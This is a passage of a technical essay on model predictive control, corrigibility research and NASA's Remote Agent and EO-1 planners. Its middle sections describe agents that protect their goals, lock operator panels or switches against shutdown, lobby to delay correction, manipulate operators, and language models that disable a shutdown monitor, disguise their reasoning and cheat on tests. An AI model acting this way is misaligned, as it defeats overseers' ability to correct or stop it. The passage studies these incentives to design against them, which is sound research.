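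With this change, r appears only in the cost, not in the constraints. The proof by shifting the plan therefore works however the operator changes r, because the controller can always keep the old a for one more step. Krupa, Köhler and colleagues present this as a theorem in *Model predictive control for tracking using artificial references* (2024): if the problem has a solution now, it has one at the next state for any value of the setpoint.

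Suppose the cart's controller heavily penalizes the distance between a and r. From rest at 0, the cart can stop no farther than 4, so the solver sets a = 4 and the cart accelerates. One step later, the cart is still at 0 but has velocity 1, and it could stop as far as 6. At the next step, it is at 1 with velocity 2 and could stop as far as 9. When it reaches 3 with velocity 3, the operator's setpoint is within range.

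The cart would in fact stop just short of the wall, at 9.9 for example, because the method keeps artificial setpoints strictly inside the limits. The 2024 report by Limon and colleagues explains why using the system x' = 2x + u, where x' is the next state and u lies between −1 and 1. The controller can hold this system at x = 1 by applying u = −1 forever. But any weaker action lets x grow without bound, and no stronger one exists. Once the controller had obeyed an order to hold x = 1, no later order could bring the system to a different setpoint. A margin excludes such setpoints, and engineers can make it as small as they like.

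If the operator requests a setpoint outside the limits, the controller goes to the nearest one they allow. In a 2008 simulation, a controller that could track outputs between −4.95 and 4.95 received targets of 4.95, −5.5 and 2 in turn. It reached the first and third, and for the second it settled at the closest value it could hold. A classical planner would have reported that no plan could reach the second goal. With an artificial setpoint, an operator who mistypes a target as an unreachable value gets a substitute goal, and the only sign may be the gap between the artificial setpoint a and the requested setpoint r. Some requests are impossible even without limits. A controller needs at least as many independent actions as it has quantities to hold, so one heater cannot keep two tanks at two independently chosen temperatures.

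The artificial setpoint also enlarges the feasible region. An ordinary controller that must end at r can start only from states that can reach r within N steps, whereas the new one can start from any state that can reach some permitted steady state within N steps. This advantage shrinks as the horizon grows. The new problem has a few more variables, and the machine may take a slightly worse path than it would under ordinary MPC, but a larger penalty on the distance between a and r reduces this loss. The original theorem covered linear models, and *Nonlinear MPC for Tracking Piece-Wise Constant Reference Signals* (Limon, Ferramosca and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to nonlinear ones.

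Convergence is guaranteed only if the setpoint stays constant for long enough. If the operator changes it at every step, the machine still stays within its limits but may not reach any of the setpoints.

### Limits with a price

A hard limit can leave the controller without a plan when it most needs one. Engineers can avoid this by softening the limit. Suppose a painted line at p = 10 replaces the wall. The condition becomes p ≤ 10 + s, where the solver may choose any overshoot s ≥ 0, and engineers add a penalty of ρ·s to the cost function at each step. The cart that starts at 1 with a velocity of 4 again has a four-step plan. It brakes fully, stops at 11 and incurs the penalty for one unit of overshoot.

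This works only for limits that the machine can physically exceed. A valve cannot open further than fully open, and Mayne (2015) insists in *Robust and Stochastic MPC* that limits on actions must always hold in process control.

The controller weighs the penalty for crossing the limit against the goal, so a penalty that is large enough for one goal may be too small for another. Suppose the limit is 10 and the operator sets r = 11. For a cart resting at a position p past the limit, the tracking error and the penalty add up to (p − 11)² + ρ(p − 10) per step. If ρ is at least 2, the total is lowest at the limit itself, but if ρ = 1, it is lowest at 10.5. If the operator then sets r = 20, ρ must be at least 20 to hold the cart at the limit. With ρ = 3, which was enough for r = 11, the cart can rest at 18.5. Changing the goal is therefore enough to make the cart cross the limit, even though the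 limit and the penalty stay the same. The dont-disturb rules in Weld and Etzioni's planner do not have this weakness, because they rank above every goal.

The form of the penalty also matters, because a squared penalty, ρ·s², adds very little for small overshoots. The cart therefore goes past the line for any finite ρ. With r = 11 and ρ = 9, it would rest at 10.1.

### Disturbances and model mismatch

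The proofs so far assume that the machine does exactly what the model predicts. Rawlings and colleagues warn that disturbances, model errors and errors in the estimated state can each destroy recursive feasibility. For example, when the cart is at 0 with a velocity of 4, its only feasible plan is to brake fully and stop at exactly 10. If a gust adds 0.1 to the velocity during the first step, the cart arrives at 4 with a velocity of 3.1. Even with full braking it would now stop at 10.4, so no feasible plan exists. Some controllers have inherent robustness, meaning that they remain feasible and in some sense stable if the mismatch is small enough, but an engineer cannot tell from this property alone how large a gust is acceptable.

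Robust MPC adds a disturbance w to the model, for instance x' = Ax + Bu + w for a linear system, and assumes that w always lies in a known, bounded set W. Every plan has to respect the limits for every sequence of disturbances in W.

If gusts can change the cart's velocity by up to 0.1 per step, its position after four steps may differ from the plan by 0.6, so a four-step plan has to end at 9.4 or below. After 20 steps the difference can reach 19, and a fixed plan would have to end 19 units short of the wall. This is far too cautious, because a controller would correct the deviations along the way. Robust versions therefore plan the corrections too. They commonly add a term proportional to the deviation to each planned action, which keeps the actual path inside a "tube" of limited width around the planned one. The solver then uses tighter limits so that the whole tube stays within the original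 ones. Krupa and colleagues describe a version that combines a tube with an artificial setpoint, so that the operator can change the goal while disturbances act on the machine.

The same scheme covers model mismatch if someone can bound it. A brake that is 10% weaker than the model predicts causes an error of at most 0.1 per step, the same as the gusts. If ice on the rails halves the braking force, the error is outside W and the theorem no longer applies. The choice of W is thus as important as the action model in classical planning, but a larger W restricts the controller more.

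Mayne points out that when random disturbances are unbounded, designers cannot guarantee with certainty that the state will stay within its limits. They instead require that the limits hold on average, or with a probability of at least 1 − ε. Mayne, who helped build much of this theory, also argued that some proposals for robust and stochastic MPC were too complex and computationally demanding for the process industries, the largest users of MPC.

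### Correcting another controller's actions

The feasibility proof uses the limits and the terminal set but not the cost function. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, used this to build a predictive safety filter for controllers that have no guarantees of their own. The filter receives a proposed action u_L from a learning algorithm or a human driver. It looks for a backup plan that respects the limits and ends in a safe terminal set, and it minimises only the difference between u_L and the plan's first action. If some backup plan begins with u_L, the action passes unchanged. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the closest action that begins such a plan.

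Suppose the cart is at 1 with a velocity of 3, and backup plans have four steps and end at rest. A neural network outputs u = 1. That would take the cart to 4 with a velocity of 4, and even with full braking from there it would stop at 14. The filter changes the action to 0, because the cart can coast for one step and then brake through 7 and 9 to stop at 10. At the next step only full braking is left, so the filter applies −1 whatever the network outputs. If the network had output moderate braking of −0.5 at the first step, the filter would not have intervened.

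When the filter can't find a new backup plan, it follows the rest of the last successful plan into the terminal set, where a simpler controller, already known to be safe, takes over.

Wabersich and Zeilinger wanted the filter to work with models estimated from data. Such a model may be accurate only in the regions that the data cover, so the filter enters other regions cautiously. It guarantees only that the probability of all limits holding at all future times is at least a level that the designer sets. In the paper's example, a simulated pendulum has to swing up without overshooting the top, although the filter starts with only a little data from around the bottom.

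The problem the filter solves does not include the goal, so an operator can give the main controller a new goal without changing the filter or its proof. But like other independent safety layers, the filter is only as reliable as its model is accurate.

*Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) notes that even small deviations from the model can make a safety filter fail. It adds a second optimisation problem with soft limits, which always has a solution that steers the machine back to the region where the original filter works.

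*Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set* (2023) evaluates safety filters mainly by the size of the set of states in which they can guarantee safety. Filters that solve a robust MPC problem at each step typically cover a larger set than those based on a robust control barrier function, but they can require too much computation for nonlinear systems. The paper uses reinforcement learning to design a filter that needs far less computation and still has a rigorous guarantee.

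## Does a planner have a reason to resist a new goal?

The theorems about MPC show that a controller can cope with changes of setpoint, but they don't show whether a controller that could interfere with the operator would have a reason to do so. AI safety researchers have asked this question about goal-pursuing agents in general. The answer depends largely on how an agent predicts its own later actions.

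### Why an agent might protect its goal

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all advanced goal-pursuing systems will protect their utility functions from modification. Such a system scores possible futures with its current function. If someone replaces that function, the system will then act on the new one, and those actions will usually score worse by the current function. Preventing the replacement therefore scores better than allowing it, unless prevention lowers the score more than the replacement would.

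Omohundro argues in *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on his website, that a chess robot would resist a change to its utility function that made it also play checkers, because it would then play less chess. He allows exceptions, such as a very poor system that accepts payment for promoting a marketer's products, or a defeated military system that gives up some of its goals to escape destruction. In these cases, accepting the change serves the system's old goals better than refusing it would.

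The argument that a planner would resist a new goal applies only to an agent that predicts the change of goal, predicts that the change will alter its own later actions, and has some way to prevent the change. A navigation unit meets none of these conditions, but a more capable planner might meet all three, so it matters whether the design itself rules any of them out.

### Scoring the future by the present goal

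*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyses agents that can influence their own reward function, the formula that scores each state. It starts with a standard agent, which maximises the total reward it will actually receive. If this agent can rewrite the function, doing so may be the easiest way to get a high total.

One remedy, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007, is to have the agent score its predictions with the function it has at the moment of choosing. At time k it maximises

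Σ R(sₜ; θₖ), summed over the future steps t = k+1, …, m,

where sₜ is the predicted state and θₖ stands for the present settings of the reward function. A standard agent would use θₜ, the settings that will be in force at each later step. With θₖ, an agent can no longer raise its score by making the function more generous.

This formula leaves open what the agent predicts about its own later actions. A *considering* agent predicts that it will act on a new reward function once its function changes, while an *ignoring* agent predicts the future as if it would keep acting on the present one. Omohundro's argument applies to considering agents. They are also harder to build, because they have to predict future reward functions and reason backwards from the last step to work out what they will do later. An ignoring agent only has to predict states.

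Everitt and colleagues used three assumptions to determine what each agent has reason to do:

- The reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions.
- The reward function carries no information about how the world will develop.
- Reward depends on the state of the world, and not on what the reward function will be at that time.

Under all three assumptions, the only reason a considering agent can have to influence its later reward function is to preserve it (Claim 2). An ignoring agent has no reason to influence it, even without the assumption about information (Claim 3).

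The proofs use diagrams in which arrows represent causal influence. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. In the ignoring agent's diagram, no such path passes through the later reward function, so the agent has no reason to influence that function, however capable it is. The method can only rule reasons out, since a path does not prove that the agent would gain anything by using it.

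### Rocks and diamonds

The paper's running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step it receives

θ_diamond · (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock · (rocks in the goal area),

where each θ is either +1 or −1. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, but the settings start the wrong way round, with +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. If the agent crosses the user's tile, the user corrects both settings. Two other tiles hold the settings themselves, and each setting flips when the agent steps on its tile.

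A standard agent changes the settings so that both are +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds. With one of each in the goal area, it receives 2 per step, whereas the original and the corrected settings would each give it 1 − 1 = 0.

A considering agent scores every possible future by its current settings, which give +1 per rock and −1 per diamond. If it crossed the user's tile, it would later clear the rocks out and bring diamonds in, which scores badly under those settings. Flipping the diamond setting would also lead it to collect diamonds. It therefore avoids the user and both settings tiles, and gathers rocks.

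An ignoring agent also sets out to gather rocks. The shortest route crosses the user's tile, and a detour would add two steps. The agent predicts that it will gather rocks on either route, so it takes the shorter one. The user corrects the settings, and the agent then plans to gather diamonds.

This good outcome depends partly on the layout, because an ignoring agent has no reason to either avoid or seek a correction. If the user had stood in a far corner, the agent would have kept gathering rocks. If a settings tile had been on its shortest route, the agent would have stepped on the tile and flipped the setting by accident.

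### An MPC loop treats its setpoint as permanent

An ordinary MPC loop appears from its structure to be an ignoring agent, although Everitt and colleagues do not discuss MPC. The controller scores every predicted state in a plan against the present setpoint, and its model has no variable for later setpoints, so preventing a setpoint change could not improve a plan's score.

Suppose a heated tank has a setpoint of 60 degrees, the operator is about to change it to 70, and the penalty at each step is the squared distance from the setpoint. The controller can also lock the operator's panel, for a penalty of 1. An ordinary controller predicts that the tank will stay at 60 degrees with or without the lock, so it leaves the panel unlocked to avoid the extra penalty. A considering controller predicts that without the lock it will soon heat the tank to 70 degrees. Each step at 70 degrees carries a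 penalty of 10² = 100 under the present setpoint, so it locks the panel.

The ordinary controller would leave the panel alone even if its model predicted the operator's visit. The predicted temperature depends on the heater power in the plan, and the controller computes that plan as if its target will stay at 60. Classical planners are similar, because no action in the action model can change the goal.

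A small change to the cost function would remove this protection. Suppose the controller scored each predicted temperature against the setpoint it predicted for that moment, and could write to the register that stores the setpoint. The plan that minimizes the cost function would then be to set the register to the tank's current temperature and do nothing else. The standard agent in the gridworld behaves this way.

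The training method may determine whether a trained agent is considering or ignoring, even if nobody chose which it would be. Everitt and colleagues cite work suggesting that some variants of SARSA, which learns the value of an action from what the agent does next, may produce considering agents. Q-learning, which learns from the best action available next, may produce ignoring ones.

### Shutdown and shared registers

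The inference covers changes of objective but not shutdown, which is a physical event that a planner's model can include. Suppose the tank controller's model includes the power switch and predicts that an operator will turn it off. The tank would cool to 20 degrees, and each step there would cost 40² = 1,600 by the present setpoint. If the controller can lock the switch at a cost of 1, the lowest-cost plan is to lock it. The search treats the shutdown like any other obstacle to reaching the setpoint. An engineer modeling a tank has little reason to include the switch, but a network trained on a plant's records could learn to predict shutdowns.

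The inference also fails if the stored setpoint affects the world directly, because the reward function is then no longer private. For example, a boiler might read the tank's setpoint and send hotter water when the setpoint is higher. If the controller's model included the boiler and the controller could write to the register, it might raise the stored setpoint to 80 to get extra heat from the boiler for reaching 60. At the next step it would read the register and start aiming at 80, which its forecast had left out. Everitt and colleagues mention a social version of this problem, in which an agent changes its reward function to convince others that it will tend to cooperate.

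### The price of ignoring change

An agent that ignores coming changes wastes work. In the gridworld, it may push rocks into the goal area for several steps and then have to push them out again. A tank controller that is told at ten o'clock to cool the tank will keep heating it until then, even if the operators have planned the change since morning. Engineers can avoid this by giving the controller a schedule of future setpoints. The schedule gives the controller no reason to interfere as long as its actions can't alter the schedule.

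Ignoring agents also leave their goals unprotected. If an operator mistypes a setpoint or an intruder takes over the panel, the controller tracks the new setpoint. A considering controller would guard against both the typing error and the operator's correction, because each would change its current goal. According to Everitt and colleagues, the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

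They also describe agents that try to satisfy what the user wants and treat the user's corrections as evidence of what that is. In the gridworld, such an agent goes to the user as soon as possible if it knows the user's information is trustworthy. It can prepare for several possible goals, which may make it more careful about side effects. But it disregards any correction it judges uninformative, and if its assumptions about how people give corrections are wrong, it may disregard an important one.

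### The route planner as a harmless tool

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group that warned of dangerous AI. One of his objections, which *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces, was that the institute seemed to neglect the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". His example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he does but has no utility function to maximise. It scores the possibilities and displays its conclusions, and the user decides what to do. Karnofsky thought that a much more general AI could work the same way.

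Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that Google Maps is far simpler than a human brain, and that in arguments by analogy each side tends to end up choosing the comparison that suits it. He also doubted that a more powerful tool would be as transparent as Google Maps. The winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings, blended 107 algorithms, and working out why it made a particular prediction would be much harder.

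The distinction between considering and ignoring agents supports Karnofsky's example better than the missing utility function does, because a route planner does minimise travel time. It is harmless to its user partly because it only displays a route, and partly because changing the destination doesn't affect the score of the route it is computing. Both facts could change without the program becoming an "agent" in any obvious sense. If its developers scored routes by how often drivers completed them, and gave the program a model of when drivers change their minds, the search would favour displays that kept drivers from entering a new destination. Yudkowsky's warning about analogies is strongest for tools like this, whose models include their users.

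### Interruption, lobbying and manipulation

In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed a way to interrupt learning agents safely. As Everitt and colleagues describe it, the agent optimises a hypothetical objective that leaves out how interruptions affect its later behaviour, and ignoring agents apply the same idea to changes in reward. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects that the method works only if the states in the model include neither the agent nor the shutdown signals. An engineer's model of a tank already meets this condition, but a model detailed enough for a general-purpose assistant probably would not.

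In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) simulated an agent whose model does include the people who correct it. The agent runs a car factory. A petrol car earns it 2 until the public presses a "stop petrol cars" button and −2 afterwards, while an electric car always earns 1. If the agent doesn't influence them, people press the button after six steps. In each step, the agent can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and use the rest of its capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

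Each step of delay lets the agent earn 20 instead of 10, and each step of lobbying means it builds one fewer petrol car, worth 2. In the simulations, the agent lobbied for delay whenever lobbying had any effect. A controller that treated the present rewards as permanent would not lobby, and would build petrol cars until the button was pressed and electric cars afterwards.

Holtman showed that the right rewards can also remove the incentive. At one level of lobbying power, the agent stopped lobbying when its reward for an electric car after the button press was exactly 2. At 1.5 it lobbied for the button to be pressed later, and at 2.5 for it to be pressed earlier. Because the right reward is hard to set in advance, Holtman built a safety layer in which the agent calculates the compensation itself when someone presses the button.

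Agents with this layer still have an incentive to protect their reward function and key parts of the layer from other changes. So, unlike ignoring agents, they have some defence against accidents and intruders, but they might also protect a layer that contains a mistake.

An agent can also get in its operators' way without any incentive to prevent a correction. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, list three conditions for keeping people in control of shutdown:

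- The agent is obedient, meaning that it shuts down whenever the human requests it.
- The human is vigilant, meaning that they request shutdown whenever they would expect to be better off with it.
- The agent is cautious, meaning that shutting it down would not leave the human worse off than a neutral level.

They prove that if all three hold, the agent's expected effect on the human is at least neutral. Without vigilance, an obedient agent can stay switched on because the human doesn't know anything is wrong. Without caution, the agent can make itself indispensable.

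They tested earlier proposals against these conditions. One of them, utility indifference, compensates the agent for shutdown so that it gains nothing by avoiding a shutdown request. In their counterexample, manipulating the operator raises the agent's reward for a separate reason. The agent obeys every request, but it also manipulates, and some operators who would want a shutdown never ask for one. The human's expected utility is −1/4, compared with zero if the agent had shut down.

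The same could happen with an MPC loop. If the tank develops a leak, the controller turns up the heater to keep the temperature at 60 degrees. The controller has no reason to hide the leak, but operators who watch only the temperature may not notice it until the heater reaches its limit.

An agent that plans as if nobody will ask it to shut down may also neglect equipment that it needs only for shutting down, or delegate work to other programs that do not obey shutdown requests. Under a later proposal, causal indifference, the agent prepares both for receiving a request and for not receiving one, but treats the likelihood of each as beyond its influence. Carey and Everitt show that this removes the incentive to create disobedient helpers. However, causal indifference does not ensure that the human is well informed, and it fails the same manipulation test.

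### Hudson's construction

In a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Hudson tries to make agents as indifferent as the ignoring agent, even when their models include their operators and their own shutdown. Hudson proposes "corrigible" goals, which give the agent no incentive to avoid changes that arrive through designated channels.

Suppose an agent has to reach a target, and the direct route crosses a tile that sends a shutdown request 90% of the time. The agent can first detour to a button that disables the tile. Reaching the target directly is worth 10, and detouring first lowers that to 8. If the agent has to obey every request, the direct route is worth only 1 on average, so the agent pushes the button. If the designer offers a large reward for shutting down, the agent has a reason to trigger requests.

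Hudson first gives the agent a free option to refuse any request, which makes the button a pointless expense. The second step replaces the goal. Every action now earns the long-term value it would have had under the original goal if the agent had refused all requests, plus a small bonus δ if the agent in fact accepts them. The agent receives this reward when it chooses the action, and it gives no weight to later rewards. With δ = 1, the values are:

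| Action | Original goal | New goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accept shutdown | 1 | 11 |
| Button first, refuse shutdown | 8 | 8 |
| Button first, accept shutdown | 8 | 9 |

The best choice is now to take the direct route and accept shutdown. Hudson proves that the construction works for any goal that does not place value on the goal itself, and that it does not reduce performance until someone requests a change. The performance proof assumes that an action has the same results whichever goal the agent has.

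In a gridworld with such a tile, Hudson trained each type of agent 64 times. Agents with the new goal accepted shutdown in 89% of runs, close to the 90% in which the tile would send a request. Agents with ordinary training accepted it in 6%. Agents that could not refuse never accepted a shutdown, and in 62.5% of runs they pushed the button that disabled the requests.

Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the prompt mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. The models still cheated on 92% of the tasks, because the underlying goal was still to pass the tests. This experiment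 changed only the prompt, and Hudson expects training on the transformed goal to produce more robust behaviour.

The construction has gaps that also affect ignoring agents. If an action blocks corrections without setting back the agent's goal, the agent has no reason to avoid it, so Hudson recommends designing the correction channel so that disrupting it sets the agent back at least slightly. The agent may also block a correction as a side effect of something else, or do serious damage before anyone asks it to stop.

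### Docile by design or for lack of operators

Hudson's agent and an MPC loop both score actions by a forecast in which the present goal persists. This design feature would keep a planner from guarding its goal even if the planner were far more capable and its model were full of operators. To that extent the older systems are a real but narrow precedent. It applies only to a planner with a private goal register and a search that never takes into account how a new goal would change the planner's later actions.

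Plant controllers leave their power switches alone because their models contain no switch and a heater or a valve gives them no means of reaching one, not because of the design. Holtman makes a similar point about self-driving cars, which are easy to keep correctable with a physical off switch that the car's actuators cannot damage or block. NASA likewise gave the spacecraft planner Remote Agent an off switch. Holtman thinks this approach becomes difficult once an agent can create or take control of new actuators, as any sufficiently advanced agent with an internet connection could. Carey and Everitt add that shutting a system down may be dangerous if it runs an electricity network, and useless if it has passed its work on to other agents.

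A developer could extend the design to shutdown by having the planner score every plan as if nobody would switch it off, much as Hudson's agent does. But a controller that plans this way will not prepare for a safe stop unless its goal or constraints require one.

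## Planners in charge of spacecraft

NASA has let planners control spacecraft since 1999. The first, Remote Agent, got stuck in less than a day, but the operators stopped it without harming the spacecraft and ran it again later that week.

Planners suit spacecraft because operators can rarely step in quickly. Cichy, Chien and colleagues (2004), in *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent*, note that a satellite in low orbit typically has eight ten-minute contacts with the ground each day, while some deep-space missions go several weeks without one. Operators traditionally cover these gaps by sending long lists of timed commands, but with a planner on board they can send goals instead.

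### Remote Agent's parts and its goals

Deep Space 1, a probe launched in October 1998, tested new technologies, including Remote Agent, which NASA's Ames Research Center and Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) developed together. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes Remote Agent's four parts. A mission manager stored the long-term goals and selected those for the coming days. A planner chose and scheduled activities to achieve them. An executive broke each activity into commands, sent them and checked the results. A diagnosis program called Livingstone compared sensor readings with a model of the hardware, inferred what had failed and suggested repairs.

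The probe had a short stored list of goals, which operators could edit by radio. According to *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000), the probe was to spend an hour a day determining its orbit and to run its ion engine for at most 12 hours.

The planner's model covered durations and shared resources, which STRIPS leaves out. In the model, for example, the ion engine must be in standby immediately before and after thrusting, the probe must hold a constant direction throughout, and thrusting uses 2,416 watts. To achieve a thrust goal, the planner added a period of thrusting, then the standby periods around it, then a period of constant pointing that covered the thrusting. If the probe was facing elsewhere, the planner also added a turn. It checked that total power use never exceeded what the solar panels could supply. When its choices conflicted, it backtracked, undoing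 the latest decision and trying another.

A plan contained 15 to 25 activities for the executive to carry out, and the planner took 50 to 90 minutes to produce it on the probe's slow processor. If a device failed and Livingstone's repairs did not help, the executive discarded the plan, put the probe into standby and requested a new plan that started from the current situation.

### Eight hundred bugs and a careful choice of scenario

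Nayak and colleagues report that tests on simple simulators uncovered over 800 bugs in six months. Bernard and colleagues list only 580 formal problem reports over two years, and a later NASA paper on the software mentions only 100 to 200 bugs in 18 months. The counts probably cover different things, since the developers fixed many bugs without filing a report.

The team could run only ten tests in four weeks on the most realistic test equipment because it was in high demand. They therefore tested variations of a few expected scenarios on less realistic simulators and used the realistic equipment only for the flight plan.

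Early in 1999 the planner began running out of time before it found a plan. It was working correctly, but its search went back and forth among bad choices. One reason was that it had been tested with turns of at most 20 minutes, while real ones could take over an hour. Another was that the project had cut the main scenario from six days to two, which removed the idle time that had made planning easy. Like any planner under a time limit, it was still sound but no longer complete, so it could fail to find a plan even when one existed.

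The team responded mainly by redesigning the scenario to avoid the difficult combinations. They then looked for the moments when a new plan would need a different structure, found 25, and wrote 88 tests around them. There were 172,800 possible starting times, one for every second of the two days. The team estimated that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of them, or 14 minutes in total, and prepared a procedure in case this happened.

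The team treated other late bugs similarly. A review board rejected 18 of 66 proposed software changes, including six of the last ten, because each fix would have required another round of tests. The team often kept the flawed code and restricted the scenario so that the flaw would not matter. This was sensible engineering, but it makes the flight poor evidence of how the software would handle arbitrary goals.

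### The wrong goal file

Remote Agent took control of the probe on 17 May 1999. The planner soon began to backtrack much more than it had in a ground test the day before, although conditions were supposed to be nearly identical. The engineers noticed because a simple graph of the search, drawn from the probe's telemetry, departed from the expected line. They later found that the probe had a different file of asteroids to photograph from the one used in the test. The planner still found a correct plan for this untested problem.

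Proofs about classical planners imply this kind of generality. But the incident also exposed a weakness in the surrounding procedures, because the operators did not know what goals they had given the machine. The difference here was a harmless choice of asteroids, but the planner would have pursued a harmful goal in the same way if that goal had satisfied the model's constraints.

The probe then handled a simulated fault in which the camera's power switch appeared to be stuck on. After several failed attempts to turn the camera off, the executive requested a new plan, and the planner produced one that left the camera on.

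### A deadlock that testing had missed

At about seven the next morning, the engineers saw that Remote Agent had not switched off the ion engine as planned. The fault was in the executive. The plan was correct, and an independent plan checker would have accepted it.

Two of the executive's threads, which are parts of a program that run side by side, were waiting for signals from each other. One of them kept a count of the signals it had received. If the count had not changed since its last pass, it went to sleep until the next signal. Otherwise it carried on and sent a signal back. The failure required an unlucky order of events:

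1. The first thread checked the count and found nothing new.
2. Before it went to sleep, the second thread sent a signal.
3. The first thread went to sleep anyway, because it had already made its check.
4. The second thread waited for a reply that the first would send only after waking.

A critical section can prevent this by making the check and the start of the wait a single step that no other thread can interrupt, but the developers had left it out. The threads had passed this point thousands of times on the ground without a deadlock.

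NASA researchers had found the same pattern of error elsewhere in the executive two years before. In *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe how they analysed part of the executive in 1997 with SPIN, a model checker. A model checker explores every order in which the threads of a small model can act, including orders that are very unlikely to occur in a test. The researchers spent 12 person-weeks condensing about 3,000 lines of code into a 500-line model, which SPIN could then search in at most 20 seconds. The analysis revealed five errors, including a missing critical section around a check and a wait.

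The code that failed in flight was in another part of the program, and its developers wrote it after the 1997 study ended. The study was meant to try out the method, so nobody extended it to the rest of the executive. More than 300 hours of system tests on the ground also missed the error.

After the flight, the researchers tried to find the bug over a weekend without help from the Remote Agent team. One group read the code and extracted about 700 suspicious lines. Another group built a model from those lines, and the model checker found the deadlock. The researchers already knew that the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive, and some of them recognised the pattern from 1997. Still, the exercise shows that exhaustive analysis can find a rare timing error that thousands of ordinary runs miss. It also shows that a proof about a planning algorithm covers little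 of a much larger program in which the planner is one component.

### How the operators got control back

The operators used the executive's low-level command interface, which still worked, to collect information about the fault, and then stopped the experiment. Either the operators or the probe's own fault-protection software could disable Remote Agent completely with a single command.

A separate manager program, part of the ordinary flight software, carried out the command to end the experiment, so the command did not depend on Remote Agent. All of Remote Agent's messages to the rest of the probe passed through this program, which first cut them off and then stopped the Remote Agent process. Nayak and colleagues write that this arrangement was important in persuading the mission's managers that they could easily recover control.

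The fault protection also acted as an independent safety layer. The engineers set its thresholds so that Remote Agent could respond to a fault first. If Remote Agent took too long, the fault protection would shut it down and resolve the fault itself.

By the time of the deadlock, the experiment had met about 70% of its objectives. The team took about ten hours to design and test a six-hour scenario for the rest. They also wrote a fix for the deadlock, but the mission's managers decided it had not been tested enough and flew the old code. During the second flight, on 21 May, a message about the ion engine never reached Remote Agent. The executive correctly stopped the engine's start-up sequence, but Remote Agent's information about the engine's state was no longer correct. The mismatch did no harm, and the experiment met its remaining objectives.

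Operators could retarget the spacecraft by changing the planner's goal list, without rewriting the program, and the planner found valid plans for the new goals. Pursuit of the goal failed in the executive, which was responsible for carrying out those plans. The planner's model contained the operating rules that kept the spacecraft within its limits. Engineers also reviewed the commands from expected scenarios in advance, and fault protection served as a backup to both.

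It is harder to say why Remote Agent did not resist being stopped. It could put itself out of the operators' reach by turning the probe, and communication with Earth was impossible while it photographed asteroids. But its planner's model covered the camera, engine, direction, power and the planner's own next run. It had no variable for an operator's decision to stop Remote Agent, so preventing a shutdown could not improve a plan. Some rules even protected the operators' access. Bernard and colleagues cite a ban on turning during a scheduled communication window. Livingstone could also request an end to the experiment if it found the power system in a state the experiment did not cover.

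This makes Remote Agent a slightly better precedent than a plant controller that cannot affect its operators. Remote Agent had an action that could affect its operators but no reason to misuse it, so the flight did not test whether it would resist them.

### A satellite that generated some of its own goals

From 2003, NASA tested software called the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment on Earth Observing-1, a satellite that photographed the ground. The software could choose new targets based on the images the satellite took. *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005) uses the volcano Etna as an example. Scientists send the satellite a list of places to watch, and it photographs Etna. Image-analysis software then looks for heat from fresh lava. If it finds any, it adds a goal to photograph Etna again, and the planner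 fits the new observation into the schedule. If it finds none, the satellite need not send the picture to Earth.

The planner, CASPER, started from an existing schedule and repaired it. If, for example, two simultaneous observations would have used more power than the satellite had, CASPER detected the conflict, chose a type of repair, such as moving or deleting an activity, and applied it. It repeated this until no conflict remained. Because memory was scarce, CASPER planned in detail only about six hours ahead and kept a rougher plan for the rest of the week.

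Another program partly controlled the goal input on this satellite. Operators chose which places to watch and what counted as an event, and the image software added a request when it detected one. A wrong detection could make the planner schedule a photograph of a useless target. As Chien and colleagues describe it, CASPER's model tracked the satellite's equipment, resources and contacts with the ground. It did not predict future requests, so nothing in the planning process favored photographs that would lead to easier goals.

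Below CASPER, an executive called SCL turned activities into commands, and the satellite's original flight software carried them out. Each layer checked the one above. Cichy and colleagues set out the protections against two risks:

| Layer | Instrument overheats from being on too long | Instrument is exposed to the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Ground operators | Check that a switch-off command follows each switch-on command in time | Check the satellite's direction whenever the covers are open |
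| CASPER | Plans the two commands together, within the time limit | Plans turns only when the covers are closed |
| SCL | Switches the instrument off if it stays on too long | Blocks turns while the covers are open |
| Flight software | Shuts the instrument down | Puts the satellite into a safe state if the covers are open near the Sun |

The flight software rejected dangerous commands, whether they came from CASPER or from a person on the ground. The new software ran on a separate processor and sent all its commands through one interface that operators could switch off. Given these safeguards, the lack of damage to the satellite is weak evidence that CASPER itself respected every limit.

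The layers were also less independent than the table suggests, because the engineers generated some of SCL's checks automatically from CASPER's model. This kept the two consistent, but it could copy a mistake from the model into the checks. In an example in the 2004 paper, the text says that an instrument's cover must be open during calibration, but both the constraint in CASPER's model and the SCL check generated from it require the cover to be closed. If the constraint is wrong, comparing the two layers would not reveal the error.

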